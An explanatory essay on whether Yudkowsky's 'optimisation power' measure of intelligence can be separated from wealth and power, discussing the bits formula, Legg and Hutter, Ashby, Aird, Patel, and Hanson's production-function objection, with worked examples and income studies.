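# Intelligence and power: can optimisation power be defined without counting resources?

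## What is optimisation power, and why define intelligence by it?

Optimisation power measures how improbably good an outcome an agent brings about, judged by the agent's own preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed it in *Optimization* (2008), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, as a step towards a definition of intelligence.

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, lists 18 definitions from dictionaries and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The dictionaries and psychologists mostly name human faculties such as learning, judgement and abstract thought. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky complained that such definitions are black boxes with human parts inside. Someone who wants to know how a mind works, or how to build one,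 learns little from being told that it needs judgement.

He wanted to start from a mind's effects on the world, partly for a practical reason. He wrote in *Optimization* that if an AI's actions lead to everyone's death, it is no comfort that the machine was merely mechanical and so "not really intelligent". The important property in that discussion is how strongly a system can push the future towards the outcomes it ranks highly.

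### How the measure works

Measuring optimisation power requires a set of possible outcomes, a preference ordering and a base measure. The preference ordering ranks the outcomes from worst to best according to the agent. It may contain ties, and it doesn't record how much better one outcome is than another. The base measure gives each outcome a weight before any optimiser has acted. For a finite set, the simplest base measure weights all outcomes equally, so weighing them amounts to counting them.

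An observer then looks at the outcome the agent achieved, adds up the weight of every outcome that ranks at least as high, and divides by the weight of the whole set. The logarithm turns that share into bits:

optimisation power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

If an agent achieves the second best of eight equally weighted outcomes, two of the eight are at least as good as the one it achieved: that outcome itself and the best. The share is 2/8, or 1/4, so the score is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and the worst would score 0 because all eight outcomes are at least as good. Ties lower the score. If the agent is indifferent between its second, third and fourth choices, achieving any of them scores 1 bit, because four of the eight outcomes are at least as good.

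Each further bit halves the target, so twenty bits correspond to a target of about one in a million. Yudkowsky used logarithms because the raw improbabilities soon become unmanageable. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he gives the example that someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. Similarly, a Toyota Corolla contains very roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and hardly any arrangement of them would roll, let alone drive. A few arrangements would make a better car, so the Corolla is not optimal, but it is still highly optimised because only a minute share of all arrangements are at least as good.

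The number of bits depends on the base measure. Suppose the two best of the eight outcomes tend to come about by themselves and together carry half the total weight. Achieving the second best is then worth 1 bit instead of 2. Yudkowsky describes the number of bits as how surprised an observer would be by the result if they assumed no optimiser was present. His own base case is random selection. He thought people judging a machine usually start instead from whatever solution seems obvious to a human. They treat it as the likely result and give the machine no credit for reaching it, although a chimpanzee or a snail might never do so. He took this to be one reason so many people saw no progress in the AI of 2008.

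Only differences that the agent cares about affect the score. Yudkowsky imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing the switch to the good setting removes one bit of uncertainty about it. By the second law of thermodynamics, this must also add at least as much disorder somewhere else, for instance as a photon of waste heat lost in space. But nobody ranks futures by where that photon is, so futures that differ only in the photon are tied. Half of all futures have the switch on the good setting, so forcing it there scores one bit of optimisation power.

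This measure scores outcomes, so an agent can score well by luck. To score a plan instead, an observer must replace the ranking with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it, and must also know the probabilities of the plan's possible results. The observer can then ask what share of all possible plans has an expected utility at least as high. Yudkowsky mentions this extension but bases his definition on the simpler version.

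### From predicting a chess player to "efficient cross-domain optimization"

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in October 2008 with a series of posts that opened with a puzzle about evidence. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a weak chess player tries to guess the next move of Garry Kasparov and then of a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". He makes the same guess for both, because he can only look for the best move he can find himself, yet he believes Kasparov is the better player. Yudkowsky explains this as a belief about how the game will end. The player expects the final position to be a win for Kasparov, though he can't name any of the moves that will lead to it.

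A passenger whose friend is driving her to the airport through an unfamiliar city is in the same position. She can predict that they will reach the airport even though she can't predict any of the turns, and she would be just as confident if they had started in another district. She needs to know what her friend wants, and that he drives and plans well enough to get it. Yudkowsky uses the term "optimization process" wherever this kind of prediction works, because he wants it to cover natural selection too, which nobody would call a mind.

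On 26 October he generalised the idea in a post titled *Aiming at the Target*. He argued that crediting someone with a powerful intelligence means predicting that the future will move up that person's preference ordering. The next day's post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, measured how far up it moves in bits.

That post also covers the case in which an observer does not know what the agent wants. The observer uses some of the evidence to guess the agent's preferences and some to estimate its optimisation power, then checks both guesses against later events. The guesses must improve prediction enough to justify the complexity they add. Claiming that a hidden mind wanted the exact jumbled string produced by thirty coin flips does not shorten the description or help predict anything, because describing the wish takes as many words as describing the string. A coin that always lands heads gives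 no reason to infer a wish either, since "it always lands heads" fully describes its behaviour. Attributing goals is useful when an observer can predict a narrow result but not the steps leading to it, as with Kasparov or the drive to the airport.

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which he discussed in a separate post on 28 October, so optimisation power in bits is only part of it. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, one measures efficiency by dividing optimisation power by the resources spent, or by the optimisation that went into making the system.

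"Cross-domain" concerns breadth. A domain is a class of problems with its own kinds of moves and results, such as chess or bridge-building. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, hit very small targets among chess positions but could do nothing outside chess. Yudkowsky said in a comment that he did not equate intelligence with bits scored in one arbitrary domain. In the discussion under *Optimization*, he wrote that breadth is part of what sets human intelligence apart from the narrow AI programs of the day and from animals other than primates. Natural selection also has breadth but falls short on efficiency. He seems to have meant more by breadth than a long list of separate skills, namely that a cross-domain optimiser can reach its goal through whichever domain offers a route. His example is an engineer who drills miles into the ground for geothermal energy to light people's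 homes. A candle-maker has the same goal, but the engineer reaches it through parts of physics that the candle-maker never suspected.

### What Yudkowsky asked of a definition

Hanson had suggested that economics already had better tools for defining intelligence. Yudkowsky replied on 29 October with *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, which set out the criteria that had led him to his own proposal. Several of these criteria rely on a comparison with flight.

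A definition of intelligence should separate function from form. The Turing test does not do this, because a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. Similarly, anything indistinguishable from a bird can fly, but knowing this does not help someone build an aeroplane. The definition should also yield quantities, as the theory of lift does, so that an engineer can tell how far a design is from flying. And it should not be tied to one species. IQ tests yield numbers, but Yudkowsky compares them to a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon, which would have been of little use to the Wright brothers.

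The need to compare minds with different goals did most to shape the measure. Average utility doesn't allow this comparison, because utility has no natural unit or zero. Adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by 5, doesn't change its choices, so comparing one agent's 40 units with another's 20 is meaningless. Rescaling doesn't change how the agent ranks outcomes either, so the measure uses the share of outcomes ranked at least as high as the one achieved, which has the same meaning for every agent. Suppose two agents rank the same eight outcomes in opposite order. The second-best outcome for one is the seventh best for the other. It counts as 2 bits of success for the first agent, since two of the eight outcomes are at least as good, and about 0.2 bits for the second, since seven are.

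A closely related aim is to recognise intelligence by observation, without presuming that the thing under study wants anything. Yudkowsky allows the observer some prior expectations about what a mind is likely to want. Simple desires are plausible, but it is implausible that the lottery itself wanted six particular numbers to come up on 28 October 2008.

He also wanted the definition to count creative shortcuts as a sign of intelligence. Taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand is cheating in chess, but most of life has no such rule, and finding a move that nobody had thought of is a large part of what people admire in a clever person. Measuring intelligence by chess alone would make the rules of one narrow game part of its definition. Finally, he wanted the definition to match ordinary judgement in extreme cases. It should give a very high rating to an entity that could build a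 Dyson sphere (a shell around a star that captures its light), but not to one that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to.

An operational test would be good to have, but Yudkowsky's definition doesn't provide one. Nobody can list and weigh all the possible outcomes of a real situation, so nobody can compute the bits exactly. He treats optimisation power as an ideal that practical measurements approximate, much like exact Bayesian updating over all hypotheses, which no actual reasoner carries out.

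### Close relatives

Yudkowsky picked out three definitions of intelligence by AI researchers as close to his own, and each matches a different part of his phrase. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote of the optimal use of limited resources, which corresponds to "efficient". The computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum wrote of rapidly finding an adequate solution in what looks beforehand like an immense search space, which is close to the part about a small share of outcomes.

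The third is the definition that Legg and Hutter distilled from their whole collection: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They arrived at it by looking for what the definitions had in common. Intelligence, on their reading, is a property of an individual agent that interacts with an environment; it has to do with success at some goal; and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Learning and understanding do not appear by name, because Legg and Hutter regard them as means by which an agent comes to succeed widely. Their "wide range of environments" corresponds to Yudkowsky's "cross-domain". What his version adds is a unit for the size of each success. (Legg and Hutter had a formal measure of their own, built on different lines.)

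An older, related idea comes from cybernetics, the mid-century science of control and communication. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted machines that could solve social and economic problems beyond human ability, and he declined to ask what intelligence really is. Ashby (1956) argues in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* that the answers to problems can be found in any sufficiently long random sequence. He takes a trigonometric equation of 13 symbols, each chosen from 50 possible signs, and codes it as 73 binary digits. He calculates that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if one reads their left and right turns as binary digits, produce those digits more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child who doodles may also produce the equation, along with any number of false variants. When the child learns mathematics, the false variants stop. Ashby locates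 the child's intelligence in this change, which makes the child less productive but more selective.

His book of the same year, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, suggests that "intellectual power" may simply be the power of appropriate selection. Ashby also measured selection in bits, and he insisted that the amount depends on what one selects from. A man who knows two plumbers and decides to ring Green makes a 1-bit selection, while his secretary, who looks up the same Green among 50,000 numbers in the directory, makes a 15.6-bit selection. In one exercise, he asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. The answer is roughly 50,000 bits if the stamp is treated as 15,000 printed dots with ten possible shades each, but about 1.6 bits if it is treated as the Queen's choice among three submitted designs. The amount of design therefore depends on the set of things the stamp might have been,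 and this set plays the same role for Ashby as the base measure does for Yudkowsky. Ashby's target is the single item picked, so picking one item out of eight is always 3 bits of selection. Yudkowsky's target also includes everything the agent would have liked as much or better, so picking the second best of eight is 2 bits.

### Power and resources in the ordinary sense

"Power" in "optimisation power" is a technical term, and its meaning differs from the everyday one. In ordinary speech, ministers, armies and rich families have power, which is the range of outcomes that their position and resources put within their reach. A reader commenting on *Belief in Intelligence* described this everyday power as the potential to optimise, as opposed to the act of optimising. An official whose signature can bring about any of eight outcomes has full power over the matter in the everyday sense, even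 if she carelessly signs for the worst of them and scores 0 bits of optimisation power.

Resources are one source of such power. A comment under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* defines a resource, in terms of decision theory, as something an agent can use for several goals but that becomes unavailable for the others once it is spent on one. Examples are money, an hour of computing time and an hour of an ally's help. Position is a different source of power, since a judge does not use up the authority to rule by ruling on a case.

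It is less obvious where intelligence belongs among these. Another reader of *Belief in Intelligence* proposed that wealth and intelligence are both kinds of power, and that people think of wealth as outside the agent and intelligence as inside. If the agent's surroundings change but the agent does not, its wealth may vanish while its intelligence stays the same. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, drew a similar distinction when he defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", a definition Legg and Hutter quote. Both proposals assume an agent boundary, a line between what counts as the agent and what counts as its equipment or surroundings. Most people would draw a person's boundary at the skin.

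## Why might the definition measure power instead of intelligence?

A reader commenting on *Aiming at the Target*, Yudkowsky's post of 26 October 2008, asked how he avoided conflating intelligence with power. Being cleverer would help the reader steer the future towards outcomes they liked, but so would being much richer or better connected. Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote for the same blog, raised the point again the next day in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, writing that wealth and power also let people achieve goals that were unlikely beforehand, and that it was not yet clear how intelligence differed from them. Yudkowsky replied that he would answer in his next post, which added the words "efficient" and "cross-domain" to the definition.

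In the discussion under the first post, a second reader compared intelligence to the quality of an engine. A perfect car can still end up at the bottom of a swimming pool, so the quality of its engine is not the same as the result of a trip. The first reader thought this made good sense, but it would make intelligence the ability to steer the future given the available resources, and an observer would need a separate way to estimate an agent's resources and compare them with another agent's. Suppose a new superintelligent AI can affect the world only by talking to people, while a man is carrying a lot of powerful weapons. Which of them has better resources depends on the circumstances and on how intelligent each of them is.

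Yudkowsky also meant his measure to work when an observer knows very little about an agent, perhaps including what it owns. The reader concluded that his definition would define power just as well, and suspected that anyone applying it in practice would already have decided that money and warheads don't count as intelligence.

### The argument step by step

The two comments are short, and neither sets out a full argument. Put together, they come to something like this:

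1. An agent's optimisation power depends only on the outcome it achieves, its preference ordering and the base measure.
2. Money, weapons, allies and high office put more outcomes within an agent's reach. They therefore tend to improve the outcome it achieves, even if its mind stays the same.
3. So an agent can gain optimisation power by gaining resources or position alone.
4. Money, weapons, allies and high office are not parts of an agent's intelligence.
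5. A measure of intelligence should not rise when the agent's intelligence has stayed the same.
6. So optimisation power is not, on its own, a measure of intelligence.

The first step describes the formula. The second has exceptions, since a lottery win ruins some people, but the argument only needs a tendency. Luck also raises a score without raising intelligence, and nobody rejects chess ratings because players sometimes get lucky, so someone might object to the fifth step. But luck averages out over many observations of an agent, whereas wealth helps every time, so a longer record doesn't remove its effect.

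The conclusion is only that the definition does not measure intelligence, while the reader's remark suggested that it measures power. Optimisation power would define power only if it rose and fell with the range of outcomes an agent could reach given its position and resources. Someone could accept all six steps and still deny that it does.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,024 equally weighted outcomes, which every agent ranks in the same order from 1 (the best) to 1,024. An agent's resources and position determine how many of these outcomes it can bring about, but not which ones. An agent with four options has four outcomes drawn at random from the list.

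A perfect chooser always takes the best option it has. The best of *n* random draws from 1,024 ranks has an average rank of 1,025/(*n* + 1), because the draws divide the list into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length. With 4 options, a perfect chooser reaches about rank 205. A fifth of all outcomes are at least that good, which gives 2.3 bits. With 256 options, it reaches about rank 4, which gives 8 bits. The extra options add 5.7 bits even though the chooser itself has not changed.

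A poor chooser might have 256 options but examine only 15 of them, picked at random, and take the best of those. It reaches about rank 64, or 4 bits, where a perfect chooser with the same 256 options would score 8 bits. But it still beats the perfect chooser with 4 options on average, and in a single round with independent draws it gets the better outcome about four times in five.

| Agent | Options it has | Options it examines | Average rank | Bits at that rank |
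|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect chooser | 4 | 4 | 205 | 2.3 |
| Perfect chooser | 256 | 256 | 4 | 8.0 |
| Poor chooser | 256 | 15 | 64 | 4.0 |
| Random chooser | 256 | 1 | 512 | 1.0 |

(Averaging the bits over many rounds, instead of averaging the ranks first, makes all four scores somewhat higher but leaves their order unchanged.)

A perfect chooser with 15 options would also score 4 bits. An observer who sees only the outcomes and knows the preference ordering cannot distinguish this agent from the poor chooser with 256 options, however many rounds they play. This is more serious than an occasional wrong ranking, because the outcomes don't contain the information needed to correct the ranking.

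The random chooser in the last row complicates the claim that the bits measure power. It has 256 options but picks one at random, and it scores the same 1 bit as an agent with a single option. In this example, extra options don't raise the score of an agent that picks blindly, so the score reflects both the options and how the agent chooses among them.

However, that result assumes that the options are drawn at random. Many real advantages give people better options, not just more of them. If everything an heir could do with his inheritance leads to one of the 16 best outcomes, he scores at least 6 bits even if he chooses without any thought.

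### A billion dollars

Michael Aird, a writer on existential risk, makes the same objection to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. His *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* points out that a gift of a billion dollars would vastly increase his ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He might become more intelligent by spending some of it on courses, or by retiring to study all day, but he could also spend it directly on his goals without becoming any more intelligent. Physical strength, good looks and powerful friends also help people achieve their goals, and people don't usually call those intelligence either.

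Hanson's example of wealth tests the word "cross-domain" in Yudkowsky's definition. Wealth, like intelligence, lets people hit improbable targets. Requiring an agent to do so in many different domains excludes a chess computer such as Deep Blue, but it does little to exclude wealth. Money is about the least domain-specific resource an agent can own, and people value it because they can spend it on almost anything.

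Aird grants that intelligence is useful in more environments than money. A billion US dollars would have helped no one before about 1700 and may help no one after the year 3000, whereas intelligence probably helps in every period. But between 1900 and 2020 the money would have helped anyone, in any job and any country, to achieve most of their goals, and that is surely a wide range of environments. Some things that people count as part of intelligence, such as Aird's example of knowing when US presidents were born and died, are useful in fewer environments than money. A definition that requires enough breadth to exclude money would therefore also exclude parts of ordinary intelligence.

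It is also unclear how to count domains. A participant in *Seq Rerun Aiming at the Target*, a 2012 discussion, complained that breadth is easy to fake by dividing a single target into many small ones and counting how many the process hits. Another replied that this fools nobody, just as buying one company's stock a dollar at a time doesn't diversify an investor's holdings. That is fair for blatant cases, but others are ambiguous. If a rich woman buys a house, a newspaper and a cure for her illness, she has succeeded either in three domains or three times in the single domain of buying things. Someone who already believes that wealth is not intelligence will prefer the second description, but the definition doesn't require it.

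A commenter under Aird's post defended the definition differently, by appealing to the boundary between agent and environment. Having a billion dollars is a fact about the state of the world, so it belongs to the environment. Legg and Hutter's formal measure tests one agent across many environments, and the agent brings only its way of reasoning into each. On this view, Aird had confused success across many environments with success in one fixed environment, which does depend on what the agent owns there.

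Aird answered that charisma and physical strength seem to belong to the person rather than the surroundings, and that both are useful in many situations. He added that in humans, strength, charisma and intelligence are all ultimately properties of the physical body. The commenter agreed that one learning algorithm might be more charismatic than another, since a programmer can build social skills into it, but thought it made no sense to call an algorithm physically stronger. He also conceded that the boundary becomes less clear once the agent is part of the world it acts on.

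This defence excludes the billion dollars by starting with an algorithm that is separate from everything else, but a person isn't divided that way. Aird still objected that many of the short definitions Legg and Hutter collected, such as "the ability to solve hard problems", need an assumption of this kind and don't state it. He did not think the omission did much harm in practice, because people roughly agree on what "intelligence" means and would not count wealth as part of it.

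### An AI that cannot act

The opposite case is an intelligent system that cannot act. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a vastly intelligent AI that runs on a disk, with a power supply and all kinds of sensors, but no internet connection, no robot arm and nobody to talk to. It can work out what it would do if it could do anything, but cannot affect the outcome. The commenter worries that Yudkowsky's definition would lead people to conclude that this machine is not intelligent at all.

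In the example with 1,024 outcomes, the AI has only one option, which is whatever was going to happen anyway. The outcome's average rank is 512, which gives the AI a score of 1 bit. A brick in the AI's place, scored by the AI's preferences, would also get 1 bit.

*Aiming at the Target* contains the beginnings of a reply. Yudkowsky writes that when someone faces a powerful enemy, he expects a bad outcome for that person, but a less bad one the more intelligent the person is. He seems to be thinking of how much intelligence improves the outcome in a given situation, instead of how good the outcome is. This is better than the bare score because it lets a general with a small army count as clever even when he loses. But the AI on the disk still wouldn't count as intelligent, because it has no means of acting and so its intelligence can't improve the outcome.

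A defender can instead say that intelligence is an ability, which an AI can have without using it, just as a pianist is still a pianist without a piano. The AI's score would then depend on how well it would do if somebody connected it to some equipment. This changes the definition, because the score now comes from imagined outcomes instead of observed ones, and to imagine them one must decide what equipment the AI would have. An early reply to the power objection took this approach and compared the source code of two agents running on the same resources.

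### Stalin, Trump and the physicists

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls being asked what intelligence was and answering that it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

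Patel doesn't claim that such men are stupid, and he calls the three living ones very competent and clever. But people who imagine a superintelligent AI are not imagining a more extreme Trump. A narrower definition, such as skill at handling abstract concepts and rotating shapes, would fit what they imagine better. The most powerful people are not the best at that, however, and Patel guesses that such skill might correlate with extreme power even less than height does.

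Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. Trump is powerful because he gets his authority from the US government, which hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about where power comes from, because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning and little else. He also mentions Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Trevithick's inventions did not make him powerful, although Britain, with many people like him, could build an empire.

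Stalin is a less clear counterexample to the definition than the gift of a billion dollars. The gift doesn't change the recipient's intelligence, but Stalin rose through a party full of ambitious rivals, and a defender of the definition can say that this took a rare kind of intelligence. The objection is stronger if we compare Stalin at two points in his life. Between 1913 and 1917 he was an exile in Siberia, and by 1945 he commanded one of the two strongest armies in the world. He had learned a good deal in between, but a gain in intelligence can't plausibly explain the whole difference in his power.

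*Isn't intelligence overrated?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the defender's side on charisma. It argues that charisma comes from processes in the brain, just as book learning does, even if nerds and pop stars have different shares of each. It says the "intelligence" in "artificial intelligence" should cover everything that separates human brains from those of mice, including an orator's power to move a crowd to tears. Aird had listed charisma among the other capabilities, though it may well belong under intelligence. But Stalin's office, police and army were not processes in his brain, so a definition that includes a broad range of mental abilities still has to exclude them.

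Patel's readers mostly objected to the inference from "the most powerful people aren't the cleverest" to "intelligence matters little for power". One asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, and whether ten more IQ points would make Trump better at achieving his goals. Intelligence can matter a lot for power even if charisma, ambition and willingness to take risks matter too. Another reader doubted that the ten points would help, because a politician who pauses to think looks weak on television. If that is right, greater intelligence sometimes leads to outcomes the person likes less, and in those situations the score would fall as intelligence rose.

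Several readers thought humans were the wrong sample because people differ little in intelligence, so other things decide who gets to the top. The difference in intelligence between humans and lions is much larger, and humans have more power. A reply to a repost of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum applies this to AI. It argues that human groups have to combine people with different talents, so power goes to whoever is well placed to direct them. An AI could run as thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goals, and each copy might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. The reply adds that Trump has little idea how much his authority could achieve because he knows too little about physics and technology.

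These replies matter for how dangerous a very intelligent AI would be, but they don't answer the objection to the definition. If intelligence is a cause of power, even the main one, then the two are different things, and a measure of intelligence must be able to give different results from a measure of power.

### Test scores, income and rank

Testing Patel's claim about correlation requires a measure of intelligence that does not depend on power. If intelligence meant success in achieving one's goals, nobody could discover that the powerful were only moderately intelligent. The relevant studies use cognitive tests, usually taken in youth, and compare the scores with what people achieved later. Test scores have problems, but they do not measure how much money or authority someone has.

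*Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success*, by the sociologist Tarmo Strenze (2007), combined the results of longitudinal studies that tested people's intelligence and later recorded their success. Test scores had a correlation of about 0.56 with education, 0.43 with occupational status, and only 0.20 with income. The income figure, which comes from 31 samples with some 59,000 people, means that people who score one standard deviation above the average on the test have incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation above the average, on average. Intelligence was not an overwhelmingly better predictor of success than parents' social position, which is closer to a resource than to a mental ability.

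An average over the whole population could hide a different pattern at the top, which is the part that interests Patel. Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol (2023) examined top earners in *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners*, using Swedish registers covering about 59,000 men who had taken the compulsory test for military conscripts. Overall, men with higher wages had clearly higher test scores. Above about €60,000 a year, however, the average score stopped rising and stayed roughly one standard deviation above the mean, which in a normal distribution is higher than about 84 per cent of people. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The pattern for occupational prestige was similar but weaker.

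This is more than the usual effect of an imperfect correlation. If things other than ability affect wages, the best-paid men will on average be less exceptional in ability than in pay, but their average ability should still rise with pay. In the Swedish data, average scores levelled off among well-paid men.

Patel's factual premise therefore holds up fairly well for high incomes, though his readers were also right that ability matters. The top earners scored well above the average man, and across most of the range more ability went with more pay. Neither study covers presidents or dictators, who are too few for this kind of statistics, and neither tests his comparison with height. Income is also an imperfect measure of optimisation power, because some people want other things more than money. But suppose two of the Swedish men had the same score on the conscript test and both wanted to be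 as rich as possible, and one ended up earning €60,000 a year and the other €600,000. Under Yudkowsky's formula, the higher earner would have more bits of optimisation power despite their equal scores.

### Is wealth outsourced intelligence?

A defender could argue that wealth is part of intelligence because it buys other people's thinking. It buys the thinking of engineers, lawyers and doctors, and even a machine is the product of its designers' thinking. One of Patel's readers wrote that his intelligence was spread across the systems that supported him as well as inside his skull. Another argued that outthinking rivals is nearly the same as outcompeting them, and that Amazon beats its rivals because the organisation thinks very hard about its supply chain.

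This is partly true. If the agent is Amazon, including its staff and software, then much of its success does come from thinking inside the agent. The problem arises when the agent is a person who owns the company. If her employees' thinking counts as hers, then anyone who inherits the company immediately counts as far more intelligent. If it doesn't, an observer must divide the credit for a single outcome between the owner and her employees, and the formula provides no way to do so.

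The worked example shows how awkward the division is. The poor chooser with 256 options scores 4 bits, and the perfect chooser with 4 options scores 2.3. Suppose the first hires the second to look through all 256 options. Together they score 8 bits, which is more than the 6.3 bits their separate scores add up to. The extra bits come from combining a good chooser with a long list of options, and there is no fact about which partner they belong to.

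Some resources also owe little to intelligence. Two countries may be equally good at engineering and government while only one has an oilfield. Extracting the oil takes clever people, but both countries have them, so the difference between the two is geological.

Aird suggests drawing the line differently. Intelligence helps an agent select or develop plans that serve its values, as well as carry them out, whereas wealth and charisma mainly help with carrying them out. In his example, becoming more knowledgeable and rational might lead someone who wants to do good to work on a more important problem, while a billion dollars would mostly speed up whatever the person was already doing, even if it was harmful. This matches the worked example's distinction between the number of options and the number the agent examines. But the difference is one of degree, as Aird's wording allows, because money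 can also buy advice about which plan to choose. The optimisation score does not reflect this difference, since it is calculated from the outcome, regardless of how the agent reached it.

### One bit for a Dyson sphere

The remaining reply is that the bits don't measure power either. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere to power an endless search of the universe for any sign that it was tricked and the coin still exists. Its measured optimisation power is slightly less than 1 bit.

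The AI's preference ordering has only two levels, with heads on the lower one and everything else on the upper one. Before anyone interferes, slightly more than half of the weight lies on the upper level, because the coin might land on its edge. So more than half of the outcomes, by weight, are as good as the best one, and the AI cannot score higher than a child who puts the coin in her pocket.

Every agent's highest possible score depends on how much weight the base measure gives to its favourite outcomes. In the worked example, an agent that is indifferent between the best 512 outcomes cannot score more than 1 bit, whether it has 4 options or 256. An agent that wants exactly one of the 1,024 outcomes can score 10 bits. A fussier agent can therefore score higher than an easily satisfied one with the same mind and resources.

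An AI that can use the whole output of a star can bring about an enormous range of outcomes, yet it gets the same score as the child. Optimisation power is therefore not simply another name for power. But the case is also a problem for Yudkowsky, because building a Dyson sphere takes intelligence as well as power, and one of his own requirements was that a definition should give a very high rating to anything that could build one. The accurate criticism of the bare score is that it mixes an agent's cleverness with its means and with how demanding its preferences are.

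Yudkowsky's extension to plans deals with part of this. If the AI cares about how probable success is, an observer can score its plan by the share of all possible plans that would make heads at least as unlikely. Vaporising the coin and then searching the universe makes heads even less likely than pocketing the coin does, and very few plans do as well, so the AI's score could be very high. But much of the extra certainty comes from the energy the Dyson sphere collects. An equally clever AI with only a battery could not carry out such a plan, and would score lower for that reason alone.

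## Does dividing by the resources used solve the problem?

Yudkowsky's answer to the power objection, in his post of 28 October 2008, was to measure a system's optimisation power and divide it by what the system used up along the way:

intelligence = optimisation power ÷ resources used

If we divide optimisation power by the resources used, a schoolteacher who brings about an outcome as improbable as a billionaire's counts as more intelligent, because she used fewer resources. Yudkowsky kept the term "optimisation power" for an agent's raw impact, and wanted "intelligence" to mean how well an agent uses what it has. He wrote that a better general can win with fewer troops, but that when two equally intelligent sides fight, the richer one usually wins. Two of his colleagues adopted the ratio in 2012 for an essay on whether AI might rapidly improve itself. They pointed out that two agents can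 have the same optimisation power while one of them seems to be optimising more intelligently.

Yudkowsky's main reason for dividing optimisation power by the resources used was natural selection, which has plenty of optimisation power and works across many domains. It produced both the bee and the beaver. But it works by trial and error on living creatures, and he estimated that this had taken about 10⁴⁴ experiments over 3.85 billion years. He quoted the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that one graduate student can achieve in an hour what evolution could not in a billion years. A definition that rated evolution as highly as human engineers would miss this difference in efficiency.

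In this case the ratio gives the answer he wanted. A human genome has about three billion letters, each worth 2 bits, so it can hold at most about six billion bits of selection. Even if evolution gets credit for all of them, it scores less than 10⁻³⁴ bits per experiment, whereas an engineer who gets 20 bits out of a hundred prototypes scores 0.2.

Yudkowsky also wanted to correct the mistake of counting resources in a system's favour. He had heard a senior AI researcher suggest rating an AI system by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that managers who count lines of code should count them as lines spent instead of lines produced. Memory and processing power are also resources spent, and a system that needs more of them to do the same job is worse designed.

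Some readers supported him with the example of a giant lookup table, an imaginary machine that stores a response to every situation it could meet. It could achieve as much as any thinker but would need an enormous amount of storage, and one reader said he would not call it intelligent. Another objected that after a single frame of video the table would need 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries, whereas the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ particles. He added that if the table did cure cancer and write a prize-winning novel, he would happily call it extremely intelligent. The example shows that people disagree about whether intelligence includes using resources economically.

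### Hanson's production function

Robin Hanson objected in the comments that dividing by resources made little sense. He thought Yudkowsky needed a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on several inputs. A bakery's production function gives the number of loaves for any combination of flour, oven time and labour. Its partial derivatives show, for example, how many more loaves another hour of oven time would bring if flour and labour stayed the same. Hanson would include the features of a mind among the inputs. Researchers already study how people's output varies with IQ, both when their other inputs are similar and when they differ widely.

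The earlier example with 1,024 outcomes shows what this could add. An agent's score there depends on *k*, the number of options that it both has and examines:

bits ≈ log₂(*k* + 1)

The poor chooser has 256 options but examines only 15. One more option adds nothing to its score, while the ability to examine one more adds about 0.09 bits. For the perfect chooser with 4 options, a fifth option adds about 0.26 bits, while being able to examine more adds nothing. Someone who knew the production function could therefore tell whether an agent is limited by intelligence or by resources, which can't be determined from the score alone.

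But the example lists the examined options separately, and nobody can extract such a list from a real mind. Hanson thought it hard to collapse diverse tasks and inputs into a few manageable groups, and especially hard to say which inputs or features count as the system's "intelligence". He found this difficult even for humans and IQ, and did not see how to extend it to arbitrary systems.

Yudkowsky replied in October 2008 by asking how an economist would measure an output such as a hypothesis, the design of a new drug or an economic rescue plan. He also thought that a production function takes the intermediate steps for granted, while a creative mind often finds a way to skip them. An AI or an economy might replace money with something else, and then nobody could value its inputs and outputs in dollars.

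Hanson answered that a production function may leave out relevant details but is far closer to reality than dividing optimisation power by resources. A market also helps people group and measure inputs, and he expected Yudkowsky to have even more trouble doing so without one.

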